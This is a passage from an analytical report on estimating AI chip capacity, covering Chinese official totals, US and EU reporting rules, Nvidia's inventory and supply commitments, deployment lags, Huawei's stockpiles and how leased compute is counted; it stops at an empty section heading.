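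The 2025 total is a good test of the five things to establish. The stage it measures seems to be installed capacity, but the wording cited doesn't show whether it includes chips that nobody has switched on. That could matter a great deal if Nick Corvino is even roughly right that only a fifth of the Chinese fleet is operating at any moment.

The biggest difficulty is that the comment doesn't give the numerical precision of the operations. If they are 8-bit, dividing the total by the H100's 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second gives about 800,000 H100e. If they are 16-bit, the H100's rating is half as high, so the result is about 1.6 million. Chinese AI data centers usually advertise 16-bit capacity, so 1.6 million is more likely.

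The date is the end of 2025, close to the period ChinaTalk's estimate covers, although some of its figures for smaller Chinese chip designers run only to mid-2025.

The boundary is presumably China's territory. ChinaTalk's 2.8 million H100e includes about 1 million that Chinese companies rent abroad, and taking those out leaves 1.8 million:

| Chips in China | H100e |
|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 |
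| Smuggled | 452,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 |
| Total | 1,816,000 |
| Total without smuggled chips | 1,364,000 |

The official 1.6 million falls almost exactly between the last two rows, so the comparison can't show whether the government's total includes smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's estimates for smuggled chips alone range from 193,500 to 1.3 million, a spread many times larger than the gap between the official figure and either row.

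The total comes from one government agency and is cited without a reporting threshold, a response rate or a list of exemptions. Operators with smuggled chips have a reason to leave them out of any report, and local officials who have promised a computing boom have a reason to overstate capacity. The official figure and ChinaTalk's are separate pieces of evidence, so it is mildly reassuring that they agree this well, though they would agree much less well if the official total turned out to be in 8-bit operations.

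### The American duty to report large clusters

The United States briefly had a rule that came closer to counting chips. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies had to report any large computing cluster they acquired, developed or possessed, including its location and computing power. They also had to report on the training of models above a certain size.

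The order defined a large cluster as machines in one data center, joined by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI. It didn't specify the numerical precision of those operations. The threshold is about 50,500 H100s if they are 8-bit and about 101,000 if they are 16-bit, so a company with 75,000 H100s in one building could have argued that it was above or below the threshold.

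The rule also applied to each data center separately, so a company with 45,000 H100e at each of three sites, or 135,000 in all, would have had nothing to report under either reading. That makes the rule reasonable for finding sites where someone might train a very large model, but unsuitable for estimating a national total.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule that would have required quarterly reports and raised the network-speed threshold for reporting, but it never finished the rule. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. By then the department had not published any total from the reports it had received.

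Later laws for AI developers set thresholds by the computation used to train a model rather than the size of a cluster. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and mostly concerns their safety practices. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission when a model's training passes 10²⁵ operations. Neither threshold shows how many chips a company has, because a smaller cluster can reach the same total by running longer. At 40% of an H100's peak 16-bit rate, 10²⁶ operations take 29,000 H100s about 100 days, or 290,000 about ten days. The total for one model also leaves out the chips a developer uses to serve customers.

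Proposals in Congress have gone back to electricity. Senator Warner (2026) introduced a bill in July that would require data-center operators to report on their electricity and water use, and would deny AI data centers a tax break. The *Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act of 2026*, introduced in the Senate in March, has a similar subject.

Proposals that would reveal more about compute come mainly from researchers. Chan, Padarath and colleagues, for example, suggest confidential reports on compute use. ChinaTalk asks for rules that would make cloud companies identify their customers, which the November 2026 rule on remote access partly does. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a system in which a developer notifies a government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the chip provider checks for that notice before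 granting access. This would give officials two records of the same event. It would not count chips used only for work below the training threshold, and at first it would apply only to large training runs.

### Military and intelligence systems

Civilian reporting rules usually leave out defense. The EU's directive exempts data centers that exclusively serve defense or civil protection, and its AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. A commercial data center with one military customer therefore still has to report, and its energy total will include that customer's share without showing it separately. Cloud companies also run separate regions for classified American government work, and outsiders may see neither the energy use nor the chips in those regions.

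Governments keep some computing figures secret because, as the UN board warns, even basic information such as location or computing capacity can reveal other things of strategic value. A country that published the size of its intelligence agencies' clusters would help its rivals estimate what those agencies can do, and publishing the clusters' addresses would be more harmful still.

Nvidia's revenue includes any chips that end up with armed forces, so totals based on sales include those chips without identifying them. Totals based on reports from data centers usually leave them out. A gap between a supply estimate and an official register may therefore consist partly of legal government chips, and it would be a mistake to attribute all of it to smuggling. Nobody outside government can say how large that part is.

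### The case for wider reporting

Supporters of mandatory reporting mostly argue that it would improve grid planning. A letter to the EIA published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026) called comprehensive information on data centers and other large loads essential for accurate grid planning, and urged mandatory annual reports. *Information is Power* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), also argues for transparency. Any help these energy data gave in judging export controls would be incidental. A law useful for that purpose would have to require reporting of chip models and numbers, which no current American energy proposal is known to do.

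The known costs of reporting are small, although opponents object to them. EIA estimates that its survey would take 12,200 hours and cost respondents $1.16 million a year, or about $830 per response. A one-megawatt data center costs around $38 million to build at the rate in Epoch's model. A chip inventory would take more work than an energy form, especially if operators had to update it whenever they moved a server. But operators already need most of that information to maintain and insure the equipment.

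The industry's objections in Europe are more about how governments use the data. In its *Position paper on rating and reporting scheme for data centres* (2026), the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE argues that setting performance standards now would be premature and potentially harmful, and asks for a phased approach. Its concern about standards is reasonable because barely a third of eligible sites reported in the first round, but the low response is a poor argument against the reporting itself.

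Reporting only to governments protects commercial secrets, but outsiders can't see the reports and so can't correct false ones. Nearly two-thirds of eligible European sites failed to report in the first round, even though the law kept their answers confidential. Unfamiliarity with the new system may explain some of this, and reporting could improve in later rounds.

Security is the more serious objection, because saboteurs and foreign intelligence could use a public register of large clusters. However, companies already announce the locations of many of their largest sites, and the objection is much weaker for company-wide or national totals. The obvious compromise is for companies to report details to the government, which would publish only totals, after a delay. EIA plans to do roughly this for electricity.

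None of this would guarantee accurate reports. The UN board notes that self-reporting does not replace external oversight. A government that relies on operators' answers has the same problem EIA had in 2018, when it lacked a good list of sites to check them against. Utilities can supply much of that list because large data centers buy electricity from them, except for sites that generate their own power. EIA's 2026 pilots included questions about such generation.

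## Accounting for chips in stock and reserved production

A "reserve" of AI chips can mean finished chips that the designer has not sold, chips that a buyer has not yet installed, stored parts that could still become chips, or factory output booked for future years. Unsold and uninstalled chips exist today. Stored parts may never become chips, and booked output is only a contract. Published figures treat them differently:

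| Reserve | In sales figures? | In ownership figures? | In operating figures? | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished chips the designer has not sold | No | No | No | The designer's inventory |
| Chips bought but not installed | Yes | Usually | No | The buyer's or server maker's accounts |
| Stored dies and memory | No | No | No | The inventory of whoever holds them |
| Booked future output | No | No | No | Notes to the designer's accounts |

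Epoch AI uses different methods to estimate how many chips each company owns. It estimates the hyperscalers' holdings from Nvidia's sales, so those figures include chips that haven't been installed, even some still at server makers. For xAI, it relies mainly on the capacity running at two sites in Memphis, which leaves out most chips awaiting installation. Comparing Meta with xAI therefore partly means comparing chips bought with chips running.

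### Nvidia's unsold stock

Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory on January 25, 2026, none of which is in Epoch AI's ownership totals. Most of it was not finished chips, as the breakdown in Nvidia's filing for the quarter to July shows:

| Inventory, $ billion | January 25, 2026 | July 26, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | 3.8 | 11.3 |
| Work in process | 8.8 | 13.4 |
| Finished goods | 8.8 | 6.9 |
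| Total | 21.4 | 31.6 |

Nvidia's total inventory grew by almost half from January to July, but its finished goods fell by more than a fifth. The company may well have had fewer unsold chips in July than in January, though someone who saw only the totals would probably conclude that it had more.

Inventory also looks small next to sales because accounts value stock at cost, and Nvidia sells its products for about four times what they cost. Epoch AI puts the $21 billion at approximately 30% of a quarter's sales, which compares a cost with a selling price. When both are measured at cost, the July inventory was about 1.3 times what Nvidia sold in that quarter. Finished goods alone would have lasted a little under four weeks.

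Nvidia doesn't split its inventory by product, so any conversion into chips is rough. If all of January's finished goods were top AI chips, each costing Nvidia a quarter of a $35,000 selling price, there would be a million of them, or 2.5 million H100e at 2.5 times an H100's peak rating each. The real number is probably much lower, because finished goods also include networking equipment and gaming cards. Still, leaving out this stock could make a noticeable difference next to the 20 million H100e that chip companies had sold by the end of 2025.

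Write-downs can hide chips too. In the first half of fiscal 2027, Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge for excess H200 stock and purchase obligations after demand for that chip weakened. Such a charge lowers the value of the stock in the accounts but not the number of chips, which Nvidia could still sell later.

### From sale to operation

Many more chips are somewhere between sale and first use. If no chips are retired, the capacity running today equals everything sold up to one deployment lag ago. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) applies this to the end of 2025, when cumulative sales stood at about 20 million H100e. With a lag of one quarter, the chips running in December were those sold by the end of September, or about 16 million H100e. The lag also affects estimates of who uses the world's compute, as OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e shows:

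| Assumed lag | Operating at end of 2025 | Sold but not operating | OpenAI's share of operating compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 million H100e | 0 | 9% |
| One quarter | 16 million H100e | 4 million H100e | 11% |
| Two quarters | 12 million H100e | 8 million H100e | 15% |

The best public evidence on the lag comes from CoreWeave, which said in May 2025 that installation took about three months. By late 2025 installation took only weeks, and Epoch AI models CoreWeave's lag at the end of that year as 0.4 quarters, or about five weeks. If the whole industry were that fast, about 18.4 million H100e would have been running.

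That is probably too optimistic. CoreWeave said it deployed over 50,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips within weeks of getting access to the data-center space they needed. Those weeks don't include any time the chips spent at a server maker or waiting for the building.

Epoch AI also estimates that CoreWeave had bought but not installed 79,000 GPUs at the end of 2025, but this figure is probably in H100e rather than GPUs. Epoch's totals for CoreWeave are 497,000 GPUs installed and 520,000 including the uninstalled stock, a difference of only 23,000. In H100e, the same two totals differ by 71,000. The power figures also suggest that the unit is H100e. The uninstalled chips were meant for roughly 58 to 80 megawatts of new capacity, which is enough for some 27,000 to 37,000 Blackwell GPUs. The middle of that range, 32,000 GPUs, is equivalent to about 80,000 H100e.

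Whatever its unit, the stock figure comes from a model in which Epoch assumed that CoreWeave buys its chips about five weeks before they go into service. Citing the figure as evidence that CoreWeave doesn't store chips for long would therefore be circular.

### The dispute over warehoused chips

Some people think the lag is far longer. In *Where're All The AI Chips?*, the technology writer Ed Zitron (2026) argues that most of the GPUs are now in storage because the data centers for them are unfinished. He attributes almost all of Nvidia's revenue growth to hyperscalers and neoclouds speculatively buying GPUs that will take years to install. He infers from the "construction in progress" in companies' accounts that more than $200 billion worth of GPUs are idle.

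Construction in progress is the cost of long-lived assets that are not yet ready for use. For a data center, it can include the unfinished building, power and cooling equipment, builders' wages, some interest on loans, and servers that have been delivered but are not yet running. Once an asset is ready, the company moves its cost to another line and begins to depreciate it. Companies often publish only the total, so readers can only guess how much of it is GPUs.

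We can learn little from the total, as a simple model shows. Suppose a company finishes one gigawatt of data centers every quarter, and each gigawatt costs $12 billion for construction, land and utilities and $26 billion for equipment, by Epoch's figures.

- Each building takes six quarters, with spending spread evenly. Unfinished buildings then account for $36 billion at any time.
- If the equipment arrives one quarter before it starts work, it adds $26 billion, for a total of $62 billion.
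- If it arrives two quarters early, the total is $88 billion.
- The total would also be about $88 billion if the equipment arrived one quarter early and each building took a little over ten quarters.

An outsider can't tell from the $88 billion figure whether builders are slow or chips are being hoarded. Even in the quickest case, the normal deployment lag accounts for $26 billion of equipment.

The $200 billion is also slightly more than all of Nvidia's hyperscale revenue in the five quarters to July 2026. If hyperscalers held all of these idle GPUs, they would have installed almost nothing they had bought from Nvidia since the spring of 2025. But Epoch AI estimates that Oracle alone had about 100,000 Blackwell chips installed in Abilene, Texas, by September 2025. Spread across all of Nvidia's data-center customers, $200 billion is about two and a half quarters of sales, which would be a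 long but not absurd lag.

Zitron's evidence on Microsoft is better. A source familiar with Microsoft's GPU capacity gave him and The Guardian data showing about 2.2 million chips, mostly H100s and H200s. Zitron values them at around $50 billion and puts their capacity at 1.993 GW. He also cites a Bloomberg report that only about 2 of Microsoft's 12 GW are centered on AI chips. In a remark he quotes as well, chief executive Satya Nadella spoke of chips sitting in inventory that Microsoft can't plug in.

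However, the two 2-gigawatt figures may not confirm each other, because Zitron's seems to cover the power of the chips alone. It works out to about 900 watts per chip, which is between the rated power of an H100 (700 watts) and a B200 (1,200 watts). Epoch AI estimates that an H100 needs 1,472 watts of IT power and a B200 needs 2,080 once the rest of the equipment is included. If Zitron's figure does exclude that equipment, the fleet's IT power would be about 3.5 GW.

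Microsoft's purchases suggest a backlog. Nvidia's data-center revenue was about $358 billion in the 18 months to July 2026. If Microsoft accounted for a fifth of that, and 80% of its spending went on compute, it bought about $57 billion of compute. That is more than the value of the whole fleet in the leaked data, and most of that fleet is an older generation of chips, so many of the newer chips could be in storage. But Zitron could not verify whether the data included chips allocated to OpenAI, one of Microsoft's largest users of compute. If it did not, that could explain much of the gap.

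The main argument against long storage is its cost. Epoch AI made this argument about CoreWeave in April 2026, not in reply to Zitron. CoreWeave added 260 megawatts in the last quarter of 2025, enough to power about 120,000 Blackwell GPUs. At $30,000 to $40,000 each, buying them a full quarter early would have tied up between $3.6 billion and $4.8 billion. CoreWeave would also have lost about $5,200 in rent per idle GPU each quarter, or 15% of a $35,000 purchase price, at Epoch's assumed $3 an hour and 80% utilization.

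This is a good reason not to buy chips early on purpose, but it doesn't help a company whose building is late. A buyer may also accept early delivery because it fears losing its place in the queue. And Nvidia gives some customers with strong credit 90 days to a year to pay for large data-center builds, so they may not need to spend their own cash for the first few months.

A backlog at Microsoft looks likely, but $200 billion of idle GPUs looks too high unless neoclouds and other buyers hold a large part of it. The best evidence would be a breakdown of construction in progress by type of asset and date of delivery. Zitron would be largely right if most of the servers counted there had been there for a year, but if most had arrived in the last three months, they would reflect only an ordinary lag. Outsiders can already try a weaker test using depreciation, which begins when servers go into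 service. If a company's equipment purchases rise for several quarters and its depreciation doesn't follow, chips are probably piling up.

### Huawei's stored dies and memory

Stored components matter most for Huawei, because US export controls restrict its access to new ones. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US under secretary of commerce in charge of export controls, told a House subcommittee that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. He expected most or all of them to go to companies in China.

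Outside analysts reached much higher figures by counting the dies Huawei already had. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend dies that reached Huawei through shell companies. Huawei's Ascend 910C chip uses two dies, so these would be enough for a million chips. Allen reported that about three-quarters survived packaging, which leaves about 750,000 chips.

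SemiAnalysis put the TSMC dies at 2.9 million, enough for about 800,000 of the older single-die 910B and 1.05 million 910Cs. It also estimated that Huawei had stockpiled 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated Huawei's output for the year at around 800,000 chips, four times Kessler's upper limit.

The estimates may not measure the same thing. Kessler's is a yearly flow, while Allen's is a stock that Huawei could use up over several years. Kessler and the analysts could both be roughly right if he counted only chips with newly made dies, but he gave no breakdown that would settle this. An estimate of how many chips Chinese companies will receive will be too low if it leaves out the stockpile, because the origin of the dies doesn't matter for that count. But including the stockpile overstates how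 many chips Huawei can keep making each year. The scarcer component also limits output, so dies without memory add nothing to it.

Huawei's supply is unlikely to have stayed near 200,000 chips a year, since IDC counted almost three times that many shipped in the first half of 2026 alone. The 2025 estimate could still have been right, because Huawei's suppliers may have expanded in the meantime. Epoch AI's Huawei figures can't settle the dispute, as they combine analysts' estimates with media reports. They also assume that Huawei sold everything it made, which Epoch acknowledges may not be correct.

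### Nvidia's supply commitments

Booked production has grown much faster than stock. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $50.3 billion in October 2025 to $95.2 billion in January 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported, then to $119 billion in April and $279 billion in July. The July figure is part of a total of $366 billion in Nvidia's filing:

| Commitment on July 26, 2026 | $ billion | What it pays for |
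|---|---|---|
| Supply and capacity | 279 | Mainly memory and manufacturing facilities |
| Cloud services | 29 | Computing that Nvidia rents for its own research |
| Data-center leases not yet started | 25 | Mainly space for engineering and testing |
| Equity investments | 25 | Stakes in AI developers and other private companies |
| Capital expenditures | 8 | Mainly equipment for engineering and manufacturing |
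| Total | 366 | |

The filing lists another $56 billion of commitments for AI clouds and for leases that Nvidia expects to pass on, as well as up to $108.5 billion of guarantees. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* adds up all three amounts, but guarantees make up only about a fifth of the total.

By October 25, supply commitments had reached $390 billion, out of $518 billion in future commitments, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn*. Nearly all of the increase was for fiscal 2028, the year that ends in January 2028:

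| Due in fiscal year | As of July 26, 2026 ($ billion) | As of October 25, 2026 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of 2027 | 92 | 69 |
| 2028 | 87 | 203 |
| 2029 | 88 | 92 |
| 2030 and later | 12 | 26 |
| Total | 279 | 390 |

This money can't be converted into a number of chips, and the filing doesn't specify how much of it is for memory. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* gives a figure of up to $160 billion, but that is the whole increase between April and July, which Nvidia attributed only "primarily" to memory.

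The number of GPUs implied by $279 billion depends heavily on the price used. Each of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs has 288 gigabytes of memory, or 2,304 gigabits. According to Tom's Hardware, SemiAnalysis estimates that SK hynix could charge Nvidia $3.00 to $3.30 per gigabit in 2027, or about $7,300 for one GPU's memory. Dividing $279 billion by that price gives 38 million GPUs, while dividing it by a selling price of $35,000 gives 8 million. Neither result is meaningful, because the money pays for a mixture of parts and factory capacity. Comparisons between companies are also unreliable. SemiAnalysis expects AMD, Google and other large buyers to pay $3.70 to $4.10 per gigabit, so they would get about a fifth less memory per dollar than Nvidia.

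Nvidia may not take everything it has booked. It can cancel, reschedule or adjust some of the agreements before it places firm orders, though changes may cost it money. The Wall Street Journal reported that Jensen Huang, then chief executive, told senior colleagues in August that he was worried about the volumes of wafers and memory involved.

The commitments are best read as a sign of Nvidia's planned sales. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia expects revenue to grow 75% in fiscal 2028, with a gross margin of 72% to 73%. That implies costs of roughly $200 billion to $210 billion, close to the $203 billion of supply due that year. Adding July's commitments to later sales counts some parts twice, because the parts delivered in between have gone into the chips sold.

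The guarantees are even further from representing actual chips. The largest, capped at $105 billion, covers part of OpenAI's lease and power payments at SB Energy's campus in Ohio if OpenAI defaults. The campus is to have 4.25 GW of IT power in nine buildings, and each guarantee takes effect only when its building is ready, starting in fiscal 2029. Nvidia had made no payments under any of its guarantees by November 2026, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías* (2026). At 900 H100e per megawatt, the campus would hold 3.8 million H100e, more than twice what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, but this planned capacity should not appear in any current total.

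## Accounting for leased capacity

A running chip can be as hard to place as one in storage, because its owner and its user are often different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, so they barely appear in Epoch AI's ownership table. Google owns more than any other company, but much of its fleet serves outside customers. Epoch AI estimates use separately, and for the end of 2025 the two sets of figures look very different:

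| AI developer | Owned by the developer or its parent (H100e) | Used by the developer (H100e) | 90% interval for use (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Very little | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 4.98 million | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | Very little | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 2.31 million | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
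| SpaceXAI | About 0.55 million at its two main sites | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates DeepMind's compute from Google's total. It starts with the 4.98 million H100e that Google owned and assumes that 69% was running, which leaves 3.42 million. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has said that about half of its machine-learning compute serves Google Cloud. Epoch assigns DeepMind 35% of that half, mostly to serve business customers who use its Gemini models, and 57% of the other half, for research and consumer products. DeepMind's estimated share is therefore 46% of the running chips, or 1.58 million H100e.

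Only the 50-50 split comes from Alphabet. The other shares are largely guesswork and may be too low. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training used roughly 40% of Google's compute, which would leave just 6% of the fleet for running every Gemini model.

Meta uses roughly half of its running chips to recommend posts and ads, not for its AI lab. Meta and Microsoft both rent chips, but Microsoft then rents them out to its own customers, so a single chip can involve its owner, Microsoft and a Microsoft customer.

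Ownership can also stay the same when the user changes. Epoch AI reports that in 2026 xAI, now part of SpaceX, agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100e, to Anthropic. That is about half of the capacity SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025, but the deal would not change an ownership table.

### One set of chips, three claims

Suppose a neocloud owns 100,000 chips and rents them all to a large cloud company, which in turn rents them to an AI developer. The cloud company also owns 60,000 other chips, which it rents to thousands of small businesses.

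| | Owns | Rents from others | Rents to others | Can use | Claims in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neocloud | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Cloud company | 60,000 | 100,000 | 160,000 | 0 | 160,000 |
| AI developer | 0 | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Small businesses | 0 | 60,000 | 0 | 60,000 | 0 |
| Total | 160,000 | 260,000 | 260,000 | 160,000 | 360,000 |

All of the public claims are true in some sense, but they add up to 360,000 chips when only 160,000 exist.

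If only owners report, the total is right as long as every owner reports, but the developer seems to have no chips. If the neocloud is too small to be covered, or a joint venture that publishes nothing owns the neocloud's chips, 100,000 chips are missing from the total. If only users report, the count will probably include only the developer's 100,000 chips, because few governments would survey thousands of small businesses. Chips that no one is renting would also be missing.

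The problem is even worse if companies can choose their own definitions. The neocloud and the cloud company could leave out chips they have rented to others, and the developer could leave out chips it doesn't own, so the total would be zero.

A better form would ask each company how many chips it owns, rents from others and rents out, and who the other party to each rental is. The capacity a company can use is what it owns plus what it rents from others, minus what it rents out. Each rental would appear in two reports, so the totals for chips rented in and rented out should match. If the neocloud didn't report, the other reports would show 260,000 chips rented in but only 160,000 rented out (assuming the cloud company reports for its small customers). An inspector could then trace the missing 100,000 to the neocloud.

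Such chains are common. In October 2026 Related Digital started building 461 megawatts of data center capacity in Michigan for Oracle and OpenAI, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026). Someone compiling a list of sites from company announcements could easily count this one three times, once for each company. Nvidia's annual report describes a similar chain, attributing a "meaningful amount" of revenue to an AI company that buys cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI takes this company to be OpenAI.

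### Models served through another company's cloud

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft do the same with Anthropic's. In these arrangements, the developer may have no control over the chips that run its models.

Epoch AI follows each developer's own accounting when it counts the chips that cloud companies use to run the developer's models for their customers. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only 20% of the revenue from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models and didn't pay for the computing, so Epoch leaves these chips out of OpenAI's total. Anthropic books all of the revenue from cloud companies' sales of its models, pays for the computing and gives the companies a share of the revenue, so Epoch includes the chips in Anthropic's total. Epoch estimates that this choice may shift the totals by around 10–25%.

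Epoch's estimates indicate how much hosted chips could affect a comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic. Its high estimate for the Microsoft-hosted chips equals 25% of OpenAI's own fleet, and it estimates that hosted chips make up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total.

| Treatment of hosted models | OpenAI (H100e) | Anthropic (H100e) | OpenAI's total as a multiple of Anthropic's |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.74 million | 1.19 million | 1.5 |
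| Left out for both | 1.74 million | 1.07 million | 1.6 |
| Included for both | 2.18 million | 1.19 million | 1.8 |

OpenAI's lead is larger under either consistent treatment than in the published figures. However, Epoch derives OpenAI's total from the company's power disclosures and isn't sure whether these exclude Microsoft's chips. If they include them, the published comparison is already consistent.

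The 10% figure for Anthropic is also uncertain. Anthropic reportedly paid its cloud partners $360 million in 2025, about half of its gross profit on the models they served. If its gross margin on those sales was 40%, the sales came to $1.8 billion and the computing cost about $1.1 billion, or 16% of Anthropic's reported $6.8 billion compute bill. At an 80% margin, the sales would be $0.9 billion and the computing 3% of the bill.

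Epoch AI has also changed how it counts Anthropic's chips. In May 2026 it wrote that including hosted models would add roughly 25% to Anthropic's total. Its September figure of 1.19 million already includes them, so adding the 25% would count those chips twice.

Whether to count the Microsoft-hosted chips as OpenAI's depends on what the reader wants to estimate. They belong in an estimate of how much of the world's compute runs OpenAI's models, but not in an estimate of how much compute OpenAI could move into training its next model, since OpenAI probably can't reassign them. OpenAI's share of the revenue from these chips used to be another reason to include them, but it has received no share since the two companies renegotiated their deal in April 2026.

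### Where leases appear in company accounts

Companies report their rentals in dollars, and a rental can appear in several places:

| Place in the accounts | What the figure covers | Who owns the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Leases in force | Remaining rent, mostly for buildings, discounted to today's value | Usually the tenant, if the lease is for a building |
| Leases signed but not begun | All future rent, without a discount | Often nobody yet |
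| Purchase commitments | Cloud services, servers, energy and other goods not yet delivered | The provider, in the case of cloud services |
| Joint ventures | The company's stake in a business that holds the asset | The venture, a partner or the tenant |

Hyperscalers leased 52 GW of data-center capacity in 2026 and owned 39 GW, according to figures from the research firm DatacenterHawk in InfoCom's *Ξεπέρασε το σύνολο του 2025 η ισχύς των data centers* (2026). But a hyperscaler that leases a building usually fills it with its own servers, so it may still own most of the chips it uses. The 52 GW may also include unfinished buildings, as DatacenterHawk's total for the whole rental market does.

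A lease moves from a footnote to the balance sheet when the landlord hands over the building, however long ago the tenant signed. In June 2025, Microsoft had $69 billion of leases in force, discounted to present value, and an undiscounted $92.7 billion of leases that had not yet begun. Without the discount, the leases in force came to $86 billion, which is closer to the total for leases not yet begun.

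A year later Microsoft's leases not yet begun had reached $329.1 billion, btw.media reports. Sean (2026), in *Leases Not Yet Commenced*, an explainer on the investment site Second Order, puts the total for Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle at about $1.3 trillion. Sean (2026), in *Purchase Commitments, Explained*, compares these leases with the companies' other commitments. The figures below are for September 30, 2026, except for Microsoft's leases, which are for June 30:

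| Company | Leases not yet begun, $ billion | Purchase commitments, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 329.1 | No total published |
| Meta | 355.7 | 454.5 |
| Alphabet | 130.5 | 802.1, or 924.4 with open orders and other shorter commitments |
| Amazon | 164.9 | 159.6 for property and equipment, 94.8 for energy, content and software |

The companies' purchase commitments aren't comparable. Where a price or volume can change, Alphabet counts the most it might have to pay, while Meta and Amazon count the least. Amazon also leaves out ordinary orders it can cancel.

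### What the dollars can't show

Nobody can convert these lease totals into numbers of chips. If landlords charged $1.2 billion a year per gigawatt, a tenth of what Epoch's model allows for construction, land and utilities, Meta's $355.7 billion would pay for about 30 GW for 10 years or 10 GW for 30 years. Meta discloses only that the terms run up to 30 years, and its total also includes energy and network infrastructure. Microsoft doesn't disclose the power, locations or landlords of its future data centers.

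Growth in these totals is almost as hard to interpret. Meta had $182.9 billion in leases that had not yet begun at the end of March 2026, according to the *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026) note in its accounts. That was nearly double the figure six months earlier. Meta may have signed for twice as much space, but longer terms or higher rents would also raise the figure. Some of these leases won't begin until 2036, and none of them belongs in a total of current capacity.

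Cloud contracts are easier to convert into computing capacity when their price and duration are known. In 2025 Meta reportedly signed deals with CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and Nebius worth a combined $7–8 billion a year, assuming the Oracle deal lasts six years. At Epoch AI's median price of $1.34 per H100e per hour, $7.5 billion a year pays for about 640,000 H100e, more than a quarter of what Meta owned.

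Very little of that capacity was running by the end of 2025. Epoch estimates that Meta was renting 91,000 H100e then, with a range from zero to 279,000. Its best evidence is CoreWeave's accounts for early 2026. Only two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, each made up more than 10% of that quarter's $2 billion revenue. Meta was therefore paying at most $800 million a year, about a third of the full rate under its CoreWeave contract.

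Meta's $454.5 billion of purchase commitments can't be converted in this way. *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026) reports that most of it relates to AI infrastructure, but the total combines rented chips with servers that Meta will own, energy and virtual-reality hardware. Meta has also promised to pay up to $14.7 billion over five years for cloud capacity if the provider can't sell it to someone else. Until the provider finds other customers, both companies could count these chips as available.

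Joint ventures can completely hide who owns a data center. Outside investors own part of some xAI data centers and will own part of Hyperion, a large data center Meta is planning. A technology company's accounts may show only a financial stake and a lease, while the venture that holds the building may publish nothing. Epoch AI credits the technology company with all of the compute, which is reasonable for a table of who controls chips. But a reader who added the investors' figures for the same site would count that compute twice.

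Lease accounting also affects reported capital spending. In 2026 Microsoft extended the expected life of its data centers from 15 to 25 years. Accountants usually treat a lease as a "finance lease", which is similar to a purchase, if it covers at least 75% of the asset's remaining life. A 15-year lease covers all of a building's life under the old estimate but only 60% under the new one, so it becomes an "operating lease". Microsoft counts finance leases as capital spending but not operating leases, as its finance chief explained in PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs*. The change cut its 2026 capital spending forecast from about $190 billion to $175 billion, although it still planned to invest the same amount.

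Meta uses yet another method, counting the principal it repays on finance leases as capital spending. Its third-quarter figure of $34.9 billion (Meta, 2026) therefore includes payments for assets it may have been using for years.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China, but for several years Chinese companies seemed free to rent the same chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency, had advised that its rules did not cover computing capacity provided as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips as companies built data centers there to serve China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

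Epoch AI's figures for Chinese ownership leave these rented chips out, and so do its smuggling estimates, because nobody took the chips into China.

The omission is large, but its size is uncertain. ChinaTalk gives two estimates, more than a third and about a fifth of China's compute. The higher one, about 1 million H100e, would roughly equal all the compute that Epoch thinks Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. Adding rented chips to China's total without subtracting them from the totals of the countries or companies that own them would make the world total too high.

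Chips that a Chinese company buys for its own data center abroad are a separate case. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) stated in May 2026 guidance that exporters need a license to supply them. For about a year before that, exporters had thought they might not need one, and NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that it is unclear how many chips they sent. A complete count of Chinese-owned chips would include these, but a count of chips inside China would not.

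### The November 2026 rule

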